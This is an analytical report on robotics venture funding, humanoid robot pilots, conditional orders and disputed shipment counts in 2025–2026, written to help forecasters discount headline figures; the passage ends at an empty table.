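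The boom paid for some progress, but most of the money went to companies whose cars were not widely deployed. F-Prime's funding totals for 2021 to 2025 add up to about $25 billion. F-Prime describes Waymo as the only Western company with meaningful deployments, and no company in its ranking raised more than $8.1 billion. At least two-thirds of the money therefore went to companies other than Waymo, though some of them are developing trucks that may still succeed.

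Venture totals also leave out Waymo's early funding, because Alphabet paid for its development until outside investors joined in 2020. Totals for humanoids similarly exclude whatever Tesla and Hyundai spend on their own robots.

### Companies that raised more and sold less

Rethink Robotics, like Universal Robots, sold arms that could work near people without a safety cage. The company, founded in Boston by the roboticist Rodney Brooks, raised almost $150 million. In 2012 it launched Baxter, a two-armed robot that cost about $22,000 and had a screen for a face. Workers could teach it a task by moving its arms, so Baxter had much the same appeal as today's general-purpose robots. But the springy joints that made it safe also made it imprecise, and many Baxters went to universities instead of factories. A more precise successor, Sawyer, did not sell well enough to save the company, which closed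 in October 2018.

Universal Robots started in Denmark in 2005 with far less capital than Rethink Robotics, some of it from a state investment fund. Its arms cost more than Rethink's Baxter robot but were precise enough for ordinary factory work. The American company Teradyne bought Universal Robots for $285 million in 2015, and by the time Rethink closed, Universal Robots had sold about 25,000 arms. A forecaster who compared the two companies on funding or price would have wrongly favored Rethink.

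Berkshire Grey and Symbotic both automate warehouses, and both listed by merging with a special purpose acquisition company (SPAC), a shell company that raises money on the stock market to buy a private business. Berkshire Grey listed in July 2021 at a valuation of about $2.7 billion. Two years later the Japanese investment group SoftBank bought the company in a deal worth about $375 million, 86% below the listing valuation. Symbotic listed in June 2022 at about $5.5 billion and was worth $33 billion at the end of 2025, according to F-Prime.

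SoftBank had backed both Berkshire Grey and Symbotic before they listed, so a forecaster could not have used its support to predict which would do well. Their sales were more informative. Berkshire Grey's valuation was about 53 times its 2021 revenue of $51 million, while Symbotic's was about nine times its revenue of $593 million in the year to September 2022. Walmart already used Symbotic's system and had agreed just before the listing to install it in all 42 of its US regional distribution centers. Symbotic still depends heavily on Walmart, much as the robot maker GMF once depended on GM.

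These two pairs cannot show how often investors are wrong, because the pairs are famous partly for their contrasts. But heavily funded failures are not rare. F-Prime lists 12 prominent robotics shutdowns, bankruptcies and closed programs in 2025, including companies that had raised over $250 million.

### Robotics funding from 2024 to 2026

F-Prime's totals use data from PitchBook, a financial data company, and cover companies in the Americas, Europe and Israel, but not China. F-Prime counts self-driving vehicles, military drones and sensors as robotics. Its "general purpose" category covers companies that use generative AI to build humanoids or foundation models, which are large AI models that can control many kinds of robots.

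| Year | All robotics ($ billions) | Self-driving vehicles | Humanoids and foundation models |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2021 | 18.9 | 9.7 | 0.1 |
| 2022 | 13.0 | 4.1 | 0.2 |
| 2023 | 8.5 | 2.2 | 0.3 |
| 2024 | 19.9 | 8.4 | 2.0 |
| 2025 | 20.4 | about 1 | 6.1 |

Funding for humanoids and foundation models tripled in 2025, but total funding grew by only 3% because Waymo had raised $5.6 billion the year before. *Robotics & Physical AI VC Trends* (Javaheri, 2026), PitchBook's own report, covers the whole world and has no category for self-driving cars. It shows funding rising by 102%, from $13.7 billion in 2024 to $27.7 billion in 2025. Estimates of growth in robotics funding can therefore differ widely for the same year, even when they use PitchBook data.

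*Robotics Funding Is Set to Nearly Triple in 2026 to $60.7 Billion* (Faisal, 2026) reports that F-Prime later revised its 2025 total up to $22.1 billion and counted $50.7 billion in the first nine months of 2026. Faisal calls these figures global, but the totals for earlier years match F-Prime's series without China. Waymo's $16 billion makes up almost a third of the nine-month total. The remaining $34.7 billion is still 57% more than F-Prime's total for all of 2025. Faisal also names seven funding rounds for humanoids and foundation models that add up to $4.9 billion, so funding for that category probably grew again.

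A few very large rounds dominate these totals. In 2025, 29 rounds of more than $150 million made up about two-thirds of the funding, and in 2021, 20 such rounds made up a similar share. In 2026, about four in five dollars went to rounds of $100 million or more. F-Prime also found that funding through smaller rounds had stayed flat for five years. The boom therefore reflects the decisions of fairly few investors, and a year's total can change noticeably if one company raises money in January instead of December.

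Chinese companies have raised at least as much as American ones by another count. The data company Crunchbase, which excludes defense companies, put funding in the first nine months of 2026 at $13.2 billion in China and $12.1 billion in the United States, according to Le Fil Robotique's *Les levées de fonds dans la robotique s'envolent, les usines européennes ralentissent* (2026). Worldwide funding rose about 185% from the same period in 2025.

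Much of this money is for robots that do one kind of work. Le Fil Robotique notes that some of the largest American rounds went to such companies, including $600 million for Bedrock Robotics, which automates construction machines, and $300 million for Path Robotics, which makes welding robots. Investors have also put less money into warehouse and logistics robots, which customers already buy in large numbers. Javaheri reports that this funding fell 28.5% in 2025, to $1.2 billion. An established robot maker can pay for growth out of sales, so low funding may mean that a technology has failed or that its makers no longer need investors.

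Funding for humanoid robots rose from $1.4 billion in 2024 to about $3 billion in 2025, of which Figure raised over $1 billion, according to the annual State of AI report. The report had predicted that funding would trail off because the robots were expensive, hard to integrate and short of proven uses. It says its doubts about deployment may still prove right, but that it was wrong to expect a lack of proven demand to hold back investment. If so, the increase in funding is weak evidence that the robots are ready for customers.

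### Valuations and listings

F-Prime estimates that private robotics companies worth over $1 billion (unicorns) had a combined value of $233 billion in 2025, up from $124 billion in 2024. Institutional Investor's *Hedge Funds Embrace Robotics* reports that 45 of the roughly 75 robotics unicorns that had raised money in the past three years reached that status in 2026. The table shows some of the main funding rounds for companies developing humanoids or general-purpose robots.

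| Company | Date | Money raised | Valuation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Figure (United States) | September 2025 | over $1 billion | $39 billion |
| Apptronik (United States) | February 2026 | about $520 million | over $5.5 billion |
| Neura Robotics (Germany) | June 2026 | up to $1.4 billion | $7 billion |
| Humanoid (Britain) | July 2026 | $152 million | $1.35 billion |
| Agile Robots (Germany) | November 2026 | $500 million | $8.5 billion |
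| Genesis AI (France and United States) | November 2026 | $500 million | $3.5 billion |

Le Fil Robotique gives the figures for the two November rounds, and SiliconANGLE's *Humanoid raises $152M at $1.35B valuation to bring human-like robots into factories* (2026) gives those for Humanoid. The Chinese companies AI2 Robotics and X Square Robot each reached a valuation of $2.8 billion in June, according to Dotson's *Chinese robotics outfits AI2 Robotics and X Square Robots each secure funding* (2026).

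The announced size of a funding round can exceed what the company has received. Tech Times' *Neura Robotics Raises Up to $1.4 Billion* (2026) reports that Neura gets the full sum only if it meets agreed milestones. A forecaster should count only the money already paid.

Who is investing also matters. Apptronik's backers include Mercedes-Benz and the tractor maker John Deere, according to Bloomberg's *Humanoid Firm Apptronik Triples Valuation to Over $5.5 Billion* (2026). Both have factories where they could use humanoids, so they can judge better than most investors whether the robots would be useful. Neura's backers include the chipmaker Nvidia, which can profit from selling computing hardware to robot developers even if few factories buy the robots.

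Activant Capital's *Robots: Valuations and The Scaling Question* (2026) compares Figure with the Japanese company Fanuc. Figure had shipped about 150 robots when it reached its $39 billion valuation. Fanuc has installed over a million industrial robots and has yearly revenue of about $5.5 billion, yet its stock-market value was about $36 billion. Investors in Figure must have been paying almost entirely for robots it might sell in the future.

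Unitree, a Chinese maker of humanoids and four-legged robots, listed in Shanghai on August 19, 2026. It sold new shares at 150.80 yuan each, and they opened at 1,100 yuan, according to TechNode's *Unitree debuts in Shanghai at a market value of about RMB445 billion* (2026). They closed that day at 845 yuan, as reported in Xinhua's *Unitree's STAR Market debut shines light on China's humanoid robot industry* (2026). Global Times' *Unitree Robotics opens 629.44% higher per share on Shanghai Stock Exchange* (2026) gives Unitree's 2025 revenue as 1.7 billion yuan. These figures imply the following values for the whole company:

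| Share price | Value of Unitree | Multiple of 2025 revenue |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 150.80 yuan (initial offering) | 61 billion yuan | 36 |
| 1,100 yuan (first trades) | 445 billion yuan | 262 |
| 845 yuan (first day's close) | 342 billion yuan | 201 |

By September 21, Unitree's shares had fallen 55% from their peak, according to Le Fil Robotique. The peak was at least 1,100 yuan, so the shares were still worth at least about 495 yuan, over three times the offering price. Unitree's robots cannot have changed this much in five weeks. The new shares were also only a tenth of the total, so trading in a small part of the company set the price for all of it.

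The amount Unitree raised in its share sale is a better measure of what it can spend on development than its market value, because the company received nothing extra when the share price rose after the sale. It raised 6.1 billion yuan (about $900 million), more than three times its 2025 revenue. According to *Unitree STAR Market debut may reshape humanoid robot valuations* (Zhang, 2026), it had originally planned to raise 4.2 billion yuan and spend up to 85% of it on research and development.

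Listed companies have to publish accounts, so forecasters can follow them more easily than private ones. Agility Robotics, an American humanoid maker, went public in November 2026 through a SPAC merger that raised about $465 million before expenses, according to *Agility Robotics becomes first public pure-play humanoid robot maker* (Rojas, 2026).

### China's warning and what a bust could leave behind

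On November 27, 2025, China's economic planning agency, the National Development and Reform Commission, warned of a possible bubble in humanoid robots. Its spokesperson, Li Chao, said China had more than 150 humanoid makers, over half of them start-ups or companies from other industries. Li wanted to prevent large numbers of very similar products from flooding the market and crowding out research.

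Investors kept up their pace. Yicai's *China's Embodied AI Financing Jumps Five Times to Nearly USD14 Billion* (2026) reported in July that 19 more Chinese companies developing AI-controlled robots had become unicorns that year, joining Unitree, AgiBot and Galbot. In October, Global Times' *Humanoid robot firms including AgiBot report rapid revenue growth* (2026) still put the number of Chinese humanoid makers at more than 140. They shipped 14,400 humanoids in 2025, an average of only about 100 each.

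Even if many of these companies fail, the investment may help later ones. The economist Carlota Perez argued in *Technological Revolutions and Financial Capital* (2002) that financial bubbles have often paid for infrastructure, such as railways, that stayed useful after investors lost their money. Self-driving cars are a more recent example. In the mid-2010s, a self-driving car's lidar, a sensor that measures distances with laser light, could cost $75,000. By 2025 the Chinese company Hesai was offering a simpler one for under $200. Several lidar makers failed in the meantime, but robot makers can now buy the cheap sensors.

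Engineers can also take their skills elsewhere. After Rethink closed, Universal Robots hired more than 20 of its former employees. Chinese humanoid makers are training many more people, and their orders give suppliers of motors, gears and sensors a reason to expand. If some of these companies failed, the survivors could probably hire experienced staff and buy parts cheaply.

A collapse in funding would not prove that humanoids have failed, because cheap parts could still help later deployment. But they would not help much if the robots still worked too slowly to cover their upkeep. Li's concern about similar products also matters, because a hundred companies that each solve the same walking problem leave behind less useful knowledge than a hundred that work on different problems. A bust could also make factories more cautious for some years, especially those that had bought robots from a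 failed company and could no longer get repairs or software updates.

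## Pilot programs and conditional orders

A factory worried that a robot maker will fail can limit its risk by trying a few robots before buying more, so pilots are among the earliest signs that someone other than an investor wants the robots. But companies describe these arrangements in ways that hide how much the customer has committed. In October 2026 the tractor maker AGCO (2026) announced a "commercial agreement" with Agility Robotics, whose two-legged robot, Digit, carries plastic bins. The agreement covers a pilot at a plant in Kansas. Rojas reports that the pilot will take place in 2027.

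### What the customer has at stake

These arrangements differ in what the customer would lose by walking away. After a demonstration, it would lose nothing. An unpaid trial takes up some of its floor space and staff time, while the seller pays for the robots and engineers. In a paid pilot, the customer also pays a fee, though it may take this from a research budget without expecting the robot to save money. With a firm order, it has to pay for the robots or pay to cancel.

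A customer who places a conditional order for a thousand robots may owe nothing if the robots do not meet the conditions, so that customer could be risking less than one who pays for a pilot with three robots.

Renting makes it even easier for customers to leave. Many humanoid makers offer "robots-as-a-service", in which the customer pays a monthly fee and the maker still owns the robot. If the customer doesn't renew, the maker has to find another customer for the robot.

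### Why the announcements add up to too much

Sellers publicize the start of a pilot because it attracts investors and other customers. Neither the seller nor the customer gains much by announcing its end. Suppose ten pilots start every year, each lasts a year, and two of the ten lead to continuing paid work. After five years, someone relying on press releases would count 50 deployments, but only ten sites would be using robots for paid work.

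Amazon's pilots with Agility's Digit robot ended quietly. When GeekWire asked in June 2026 whether Amazon was an active customer, Agility said it had "completed multiple pilots" there and hoped to return with its next robot. The robots had been able to do the work. Two Digits moved empty totes at a warehouse near Seattle in 2023, but only in an area closed to staff, according to *Agility上市，人形机器人开始计算“转化率”*, a column on the Chinese business site 钛媒体. When the companies discussed expanding, Amazon pointed out that its own wheeled robot had needed three or four years of safety certification, and asked how a robot that has to keep its balance would pass.

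Journalists can also report a planned deployment as one that has already happened. The logistics company GXO has used Digit at a warehouse in Georgia and plans to add sites in North Carolina and Tennessee in 2027. But 商傳媒's *物流巨頭GXO擴大自動化 擬引進千台人形機器人* (2026), a Taiwanese news report, describes the robots as having worked in all three states since 2023.

### Two robot pilots at Walmart

A pilot can grow very large and still fail. Bossa Nova Robotics made wheeled robots that rolled along store aisles and used cameras to find missing goods and wrong prices. Walmart tried them in about 50 stores in 2017, and in January 2020 the companies planned to expand to 1,000. Walmart ended the contract later that year, when the robots were in about 500 stores. More Walmart workers were walking the aisles during the pandemic to collect online orders, and they could spot many of the same problems.

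A forecast of lasting adoption based on the expansion would have been wrong about Bossa Nova but right about shelf scanning. By late 2022, Sam's Club, which Walmart owns, had put scanners on floor-cleaning robots in nearly 600 stores.

Walmart's pilot with Symbotic, a warehouse automation company, led to a commitment to a fleet after about four years. The two began working together at a Florida distribution center in 2017. In 2021 Walmart agreed to install the system in 25 regional distribution centers, and in 2022 it extended the agreement to all 42. Installation takes years more.

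In 2019 Bossa Nova would have led Symbotic by hundreds to one in a count of sites. Its robots needed few changes to a store, so Walmart could add or remove them quickly. Symbotic's system fills much of a building, so customers are slow to install it and unlikely to remove it. Humanoids are more like Bossa Nova's robots. Their makers promote them as fitting into existing buildings, which means a customer can also send them back without rebuilding anything.

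### Humanoids in car plants

Figure has published some of the most detailed results of a humanoid pilot. During 2025 its robots loaded sheet-metal parts for welding at BMW's plant in South Carolina. Figure says that over about 11 months they ran for more than 1,250 hours, loaded over 90,000 parts and contributed to more than 30,000 cars.

These numbers work out to 26 hours a week, about half of what one robot would run in five ten-hour shifts. They also imply an average of 72 parts an hour, a little over half of Figure's target of three parts every 84 seconds, or about 129 an hour. The robots may have spent some of the time waiting for the production line. Figure also set a target of zero interventions per shift, but that does not show how often people actually had to step in. Figure retired the robots afterwards, so this was a completed trial of one task.

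Other pilots in car plants are harder to assess. Mercedes-Benz and the American company Apptronik announced in March 2024 that they would try Apptronik's humanoid, Apollo, for jobs such as bringing parts to assembly workers. The announcement did not include the number of robots in the trial.

The Chinese company UBTECH has tested its Walker robots in the plants of several carmakers, including BYD and Nio. In early 2026 one of its executives said that the latest model was 30–50% as productive as a person, and only at certain tasks, such as stacking boxes and checking quality. By the payback formula, a robot like that would be hard to justify on a single shift. Several of UBTECH's largest orders in 2025 were for robots that do no factory work. The orders came from data-collection centers, where people guide robots through tasks to produce training data.

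### How many Digits are at work

Agility's customers are better documented, mainly because the company is now publicly traded. *The Humanoid Deployment Ledger* (2026), an investment blog by Nexithon Technologies, compares Agility's filings and investor slides with its customers' statements. The table combines the blog's counts with the details above.

| Customer | Status | Digits |
| --- | --- | --- |
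| GXO | Rental agreement since June 2024 | 3 |
| Schaeffler (car parts) | In use at US plants | 3 according to Schaeffler, 8 according to Agility |
| Toyota Canada | Rental agreement after a pilot | 7 contracted, 3 of them being deployed in April 2026 |
| Mercado Libre (online retail) | Deal announced, tests to follow | no count |
| Amazon | Pilots completed | no count |
| AGCO | Pilot planned for 2027 | none yet |

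The first three customers have between 9 and 18 robots, depending on whose count is right and whether all of Toyota's have arrived.

Sources also differ on the status of Agility's nine customer sites. Crowe (2026), in *Agility Robotics reports $1.8M revenue ahead of humanoid SPAC*, describes Digit as deployed at all nine. 智东西's *美国人形机器人第一股要来了！去年营收1195万，估值167亿元* (2026), a Chinese report on the same filing, describes the robots as in use there or soon to be. Nexithon Technologies calls the nine sites "committed" and finds only one deployment, at GXO's warehouse in Flowery Branch, Georgia, that a customer has confirmed with a count of work done.

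### Three years at GXO

GXO began a pilot with Digit in late 2023 and signed a multi-year rental agreement in June 2024, according to MoveTheNeedle.news' *Agility joins Nasdaq as Digit humanoid robots expand* (2026). The Digit robots lift totes off wheeled robots and place them on conveyors. GXO says the Digits have moved more than 100,000 totes.

Agility first announced the figure of 100,000 totes in November 2025, about 17 months after the agreement began. If the warehouse worked five days a week, its Digits together moved about 270 totes a day, which a person moving one tote a minute could do in four and a half hours. GXO and Agility were still quoting 100,000 in October 2026, so the figure can't be used to estimate the pace since November 2025. Agility also reports about 98% accuracy while the robots are on task, but Nexithon Technologies notes that nobody publishes totes per robot per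 hour or the share of tasks that need a person.

Agility's supporters and GXO seem to disagree about whether the robots are still in a trial. Koetsier (2026) writes in *Agility's First Humanoid Robot Customer Just Came Back For More* that Digit's work in Georgia "isn't just a pilot program anymore." But 钛媒体 reports that GXO said in August it had run 45 humanoid pilots with various suppliers and had no humanoids in production. GXO pays for the robots at Flowery Branch, so the difference between a pilot and production may be whether the warehouse relies on them.

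Two months later, GXO agreed to use Digit at two more warehouses. EconoTimes' *GXO Plans Humanoid Robot Rollout at Two More U.S. Sites in 2027* (2026) reports that work will start there in early 2027 with the current model, Digit 4. This counts as a repeat order and is probably the best evidence of demand that any American humanoid maker has. Still, the second site comes more than three years after the first pilot.

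The order is also weaker evidence than repeat orders usually are. Customers normally buy more of a machine because the first ones were profitable, but GXO's chief executive, Patrick Kelleher, said the company had not yet earned a return on humanoids and expected one to be a couple of years away. The column in 钛媒体 suggests that GXO is paying to learn whether a second site takes less time and fewer engineers than the first. If it does, the cost of each new site should fall, and later orders would be stronger evidence.

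### What the accounts show

In September 2026 Agility's financial results became public in an S-4, a document that American regulators require for certain mergers. Crowe reports revenue of $1.8 million in 2025 and an operating loss of $140 million. Sankar (2026), in *Agility Robotics*, a venture investor's analysis of the filing, breaks the revenue down:

- Sales of robots brought in about $1.55 million, or 87% of the total.
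- Deployment and professional services, which include all rental income, brought in $213,349, down from $244,375 in 2024.

Agility plans to rent out its next model, Digit 5, for $8,500 a month. At that price, $213,349 would rent about two robots for a year. The older robots may rent for less, but some of the $213,349 was for training and software support. Fortune (2024) reported in July that Agility was already getting monthly revenue from GXO. This was evidently true, but the amounts were small.

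Revenue then fell to $174,362 in the first half of 2026, from about $625,000 a year earlier, because Agility sold no robots. Even if all of that revenue had been rent at the new price, it would have come from only three or four robots.

Agility says Digit has worked more than 65,000 hours. Excluding robot sales, the company took in about $720,000 from the start of 2024 to the middle of 2026, or about $11 for each of those hours. Some of the hours may be from before 2024 or from robots that customers had bought. Still, $11 is less than half the $24–28 an hour that Sankar estimates an American warehouse worker costs, including taxes and benefits or an agency's fee. Digit probably worked many of the hours in free or cheap trials.

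Related parties, such as companies that own shares in Agility, accounted for nearly two-thirds of its revenue in 2025 and about 70% in the first half of 2026. One unnamed investor ordered five robots for $1.05 million, which made up most of the 2025 total. Schaeffler is both an investor and a customer (Agility Robotics, 2024). These sales are weaker evidence of demand than others because an investor may buy robots partly to help a company it owns shares in. They are still some evidence, because the investor may have invested after seeing the robots work and wanting more of them.

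Accounts can also contain signs that deployments ended without an announcement. In 2025 Agility wrote $2.8 million off the value of its property and equipment, which consists mainly of robots at customers' sites. The filing does not identify which assets lost value. Sankar suspects that older robots were leaving the fleet before reaching the five-year life that Agility assumes in its plans.

### The $300 million order

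Agility advertises more than $300 million in "committed" orders for Digit 5. According to its filings, these orders are a single three-year rental contract with a related party for 1,000 robots. The price is about $100,000 per robot per year, close to the standard rent of $102,000. But the contract depends on milestones, features and specifications that the robots have yet to meet.

The customer also receives warrants, which are rights to buy Agility shares at a set price. 智东西 reports that the customer gets 453 warrants per robot if it orders at least 1,000 robots. The warrants take effect as the robots enter service, and Agility will have to subtract their value from its revenue. They are effectively a discount, so the deal is weaker evidence that anyone would rent 1,000 robots at full price.

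Agility also has to pay for the robots long before the rent covers their cost. Parts for one Digit 5 cost about $150,000 at launch, according to Sankar, so parts for 1,000 would cost about $150 million. Agility can probably afford this with the roughly $465 million from its listing, but its operations used $86 million in the first half of 2026. It expects parts to cost half as much once it makes 1,000 robots a year, which it can do only if orders like this one go ahead.

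The timing is doubtful too. Agility had built about ten Digit 5 robots by November 2026. It plans to supply a few early customers in the first half of 2027 and begin general sales at the end of the year. In September, 智东西 had reported a launch at the end of 2026, so the launch may have slipped by a year, unless the two dates refer to different stages. The S-4 shows about 800 Digit 5 robots in operation during 2027, which would be hard to achieve if most customers cannot get one until December. *Agility Digit Deployment Tracker (2026)*, from the market-research blog New Market Pitch, forecasts that 1,000 Digits will be deployed in 2028 or 2029.

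Even if all 1,000 robots arrive, the customer might not renew after three years. Sankar calculates that, at $8,500 a month, a Digit must run for about 330 hours a month, or roughly two shifts, to match the hourly cost of a warehouse worker. On one shift it costs about $49 an hour, around twice as much as the worker. The comparison assumes that Digit works as fast as a person.

### GXO's letter of intent with Apptronik

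In November 2026, a few weeks after extending its agreement with Agility, GXO signed a letter of intent for up to 1,000 of Apptronik's Apollo robots. *GXO and Apptronik plan rollout of up to 1,000 humanoid robots* (Robotics & Automation News, 2026) reports that the companies will begin expanded trials in 2027, covering work such as picking, packing and sorting. If the robots meet agreed targets for productivity, safety and operations, the companies intend to start deploying them in North America in late 2027 and to reach up to 1,000 worldwide over four years.

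Apollo reached 96% of a person's work rate in tests of warehouse tasks such as assembling kits of parts, according to 商傳媒, but it has yet to do so in a working warehouse.

The reports do not describe GXO as an investor in Apptronik, so its interest is better evidence of demand than a related party's. But GXO has committed to less than Agility's customer, which has a contract with a length and a price, while GXO has announced an intention and a maximum. GXO also has a rental agreement with a third humanoid maker, Reflex Robotics. It can test all three robots and order only the best one. A forecaster who added up every maker's plans for GXO could therefore count the same warehouse job three times.

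GXO has more than 1,000 sites and 150,000 employees. Even if it takes all 1,000 Apollos, it will average about one per site.

### How to discount an order

A conditional order can be turned into an expected number of robots at work by a given date:

expected robots = N × p × s × d

N is the number of robots in the headline, p is the chance that the robots meet the conditions, s is the share of N that the customer then takes, and d is the share of those that arrive by the date. The percentages below are rough guesses to show how the method works.

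| | Agility's order | GXO and Apptronik |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Number in the headline | 1,000 | up to 1,000 |
| Chance of meeting the conditions | 50% | 40% |
| Share taken if they do | 80% | 50% |
| Share of those at work by the end of 2028 | 60% | 25% |
| Expected robots at work by the end of 2028 | 240 | 50 |

The two headlines add up to 2,000 robots, and the expected total is 290. More optimistic percentages of 80, 100 and 80 for Agility and 80, 80 and 25 for Apptronik would give 800 robots, or 40% of the headline total.

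The actual number could easily be far from the expected one, because both orders depend on humanoids being safe enough to work near people. An accident or a strict new safety rule could delay both. The chance of both orders failing their conditions would be 30% (0.5 × 0.6) if they were independent, but it is probably higher because they share this risk.

Whether the buyer is independent of the maker matters less for counting these robots than for predicting what other customers will do. A robot rented by an investor in the maker does the same work as any other, but the investor's order is weaker evidence that the robot is good enough to sell widely. Suppose we start with a 20% chance that a humanoid is that good, and that an independent company would place a large order 30% of the time if it is and 5% of the time if it is not. An order from that company would raise our estimate to 60%. If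 an investor would order 60% of the time in the first case and 40% in the second, its order would raise the estimate only to 27%.

Companies eagerly publicize the start of deployments, so silence after an expected start date suggests a delay. Suppose a forecaster gives a 40% chance that GXO will have its first Apollos working under the new agreement by the end of 2027, and a 90% chance that the companies would promptly announce it if so. If they have announced nothing by early 2028, the chance that the robots started on time falls to about 6%. The robots might still arrive later, but the forecaster should lower the estimates for 2028 without waiting for a reported delay.

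## Humanoid production and shipment counts

Many conditional orders never lead to deliveries, so forecasters usually trust shipments more. Companies, nearly all of them Chinese, shipped tens of thousands of humanoids in 2026, but the organizations that count shipments disagree by up to a factor of two. In the most detailed breakdown, fewer than one robot in five went to a factory or warehouse.

### Five counts of the same six months

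Three market research firms published worldwide totals of humanoids for the first half of 2026. Counterpoint Research (2026) counted more than 22,000. Smart Analytics Global counted about 19,100, according to TechRepublic's *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge 272% as Chinese Vendors Capture 97% Share* (2026). IDC counted nearly 25,000, according to IT之家's *今年上半年全球人形机器人出货近2.5万台同比增长432.1%，中国独占1.9万台* (2026). The table includes their figures for the two largest makers, AgiBot and Unitree. IDC's figure for AgiBot comes from Gasgoo's *AgiBot Leads Global Humanoid Robot Shipments With Over 8,600 Units in H1* (2026).

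| Tracker | First half of 2026 | Growth in a year | First half of 2025 | AgiBot, 2026 | Unitree, 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Smart Analytics Global | 19,100 | 272% | 5,100 | 8,400 | 5,900 |
| Counterpoint Research | over 22,000 | nearly 300% | about 5,500 | 9,700 | over 7,000 |
| IDC | nearly 25,000 | 432% | about 4,700 | over 8,600 | not given |

GDN Online (2026) gives the 5,100 for 2025, and the other two figures for that year follow from the growth rates.

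IDC's total is 31% higher than Smart Analytics Global's, and the two firms disagree even more about growth. IDC's count rose to 5.3 times its level a year earlier, and Smart Analytics Global's rose to 3.7 times. Calculating growth rates evidently did not cancel out the trackers' errors. One possible reason is that only some trackers counted new kinds of robot that went on sale, such as small models for the home.

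Two Chinese industry groups give much higher totals. The Humanoid Robot Scene Application Alliance says Chinese makers alone shipped over 30,000 humanoids, according to ChinaTechNews (2026). The China Humanoid Robotics and Embodied Intelligence Committee of 100 counted over 40,000, according to *China's H1 humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 units* (Tao and Zhang, 2026). The committee puts this at 97% of the world total, which would be about 41,000. Its report did not disclose how it counted, according to *China's humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 in H1 amid factory push* (廖, 2026).

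The committee's total is hard to reconcile with estimates for individual companies. If AgiBot and Unitree shipped about 16,700 robots, as Counterpoint Research estimates, other Chinese makers must have shipped over 23,000 to reach that total. Yet the next three companies in Counterpoint's ranking, Galbot, UBTECH and Leju, shipped only about 2,700 combined.

Small home robots might explain much of the gap. *上半年中国人形机器人出货量已超过4万台，广东贡献量如何？* (杭, 2026) reports that UBTECH had taken 13,361 orders for its U1 by the end of June. The U1 is part of UBTECH's brand for companionship, education and entertainment at home. These are orders rather than shipments, and there is no evidence that the committee counted them, but a single popular product of this kind could add thousands to a national total.

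### What counts as a humanoid, and as a shipment

The totals depend heavily on whether they include smaller robots. IDC's count of 5,200 AgiBot humanoids for 2025 included only 1,300 full-size ones, according to the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN (2026). According to the Shenzhen Development and Reform Commission's *UBTECH leads world in full-size* (2026), UBTECH sold 1,079 full-size humanoids that year, which it defines as robots over 160 cm tall that are neither toys nor remote-controlled. The IFR's much lower total for 2025 also covers only full-size models.

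Shipment counts weight every robot equally, although prices differ widely. UBTECH's full-size humanoids brought in 820 million yuan in 2025, or about 760,000 yuan ($110,000) each, including services. Unitree's humanoids provided just over half of its revenue of nearly 1.7 billion yuan, according to I-Connect007's *China’s Humanoid Robot Output to Up 94% in 2026*. That is roughly 166,000 yuan ($24,000) each, so UBTECH's revenue per robot was more than four times Unitree's.

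Excluding wheeled models would remove many of the robots closest to factory work. AgiBot's G2, which inspects tablet computers at a Longcheer factory in Nanchang, moves on wheels, and so does Galbot's heavy-load model, launched in January 2026. Counterpoint Research evidently counts wheeled robots, since it discusses both models in explaining the companies' shipments.

Trackers also differ on whether a robot has to reach a customer to be counted. For 2025, Counterpoint gave Tesla nearly 5% of 16,000 installations worldwide, or almost 800 robots, and attributed that share to the company's increased production, according to Robotics & Automation News (2026). The consultancy Omdia put Tesla in a group of makers that shipped 150 to 500 robots each, according to CGTN (2026). Both counts include Tesla even though it had not yet begun shipping humanoids to customers. Tesla's 2025 total would be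 zero under the rule Morgan Stanley uses in its forecast for China, which, according to Shanghai Stock Exchange (2026), covers only external sales and excludes prototypes, trials before an order and robots that makers use themselves.

Counterpoint does not seem to separate installations from shipments either. It forecasts more than 50,000 shipments in 2026 and calls this 210% growth, which is correct only if the starting point is the 16,000 "installations" of 2025.

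China's share of the market depends on whether one counts makers or buyers. *China accounts for 77.9% of global humanoid robot shipments in H1* (TechNode, 2026) and *Humanoid Robot Shipments Jump 432%, China Has 95% Market Share* (Koetsier, 2026) both use IDC's data. The 77.9% figure probably describes robots sold in China, and the 95% figure robots made by Chinese companies. Smart Analytics Global puts the share of Chinese makers at over 97% and that of Chinese customers at over 85%. TechRepublic adds that recent American rules generally keep new foreign-made models off the US market. Low shipments to the United States may therefore reflect those rules as well as weak demand.

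### Unitree's and AgiBot's own figures

Unitree's prospectus, which it had to publish before listing its shares, shows that it built 5,716 humanoids in 2025, shipped 5,511 and booked sales of 5,215, according to 廖. At the end of the year, customers had not yet accepted some of the shipped robots. Sales were only 9% below production, so a forecaster could have used either figure for Unitree without much error.

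The trackers were further off. Omdia estimated that Unitree had shipped 4,200 humanoids, 24% fewer than the prospectus shows. Omdia and IDC both ranked AgiBot first in the world for 2025, with 5,100 to 5,200 robots, but Unitree had shipped more. Trackers' figures for small private makers deserve even less trust, given the size of Omdia's error on one of the two largest makers.

AgiBot publishes less. Shanghai Municipal Government's *Humanoid robots to see 'large-scale deployment'* (2026) says the company "achieved production of 15,000 humanoid robots" in June. This must be a running total rather than one month's output, because Global Times reports that AgiBot had built 20,000 in all by September.

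If Counterpoint's count of 9,700 is right, AgiBot shipped about 14,900 robots in 2025 and the first half of 2026. That is almost every robot it had built by June, which would leave very few for its own use, even though it runs a data factory where its robots produce training data. IDC's lower count would leave about 1,200. Some of the shipped robots may have gone to BOTSHARE, a rental platform that AgiBot has invested in, according to Counterpoint Research's *Chinese Enterprises Leading Global Commercialization Wave of Humanoid Robots* (2026). Shipments to BOTSHARE would be weak evidence of demand, like Agility's sales to its own investors.

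Humanoid revenue has grown more slowly than shipments. According to IDC, worldwide revenue rose 323% from a year earlier to over $740 million in the first half of 2026, while shipments rose 432%. Average revenue per robot therefore fell by about a fifth, to roughly $30,000.

Unitree seems to have moved toward much cheaper models. Xinhua's *IPO, athletic feats and mass deployment show China's robot momentum* (2026) puts its half-year revenue at about 1.15 billion yuan, up 49%. If humanoids again provided half of this and Unitree shipped 7,000 of them, each brought in about 84,000 yuan, half as much as in 2025. AgiBot's revenue was close to 2 billion yuan. If all of its revenue came from humanoids, each brought in about 200,000 yuan in both periods. A forecaster who looks only at shipments will therefore overestimate how fast customer spending is growing.

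### What buyers use them for

Counterpoint Research gives the most complete breakdown for the first half of 2026. The robot counts below were calculated by multiplying its percentages by a total of 22,000.

| Use | Share of shipments | Robots |
| --- | --- | --- |
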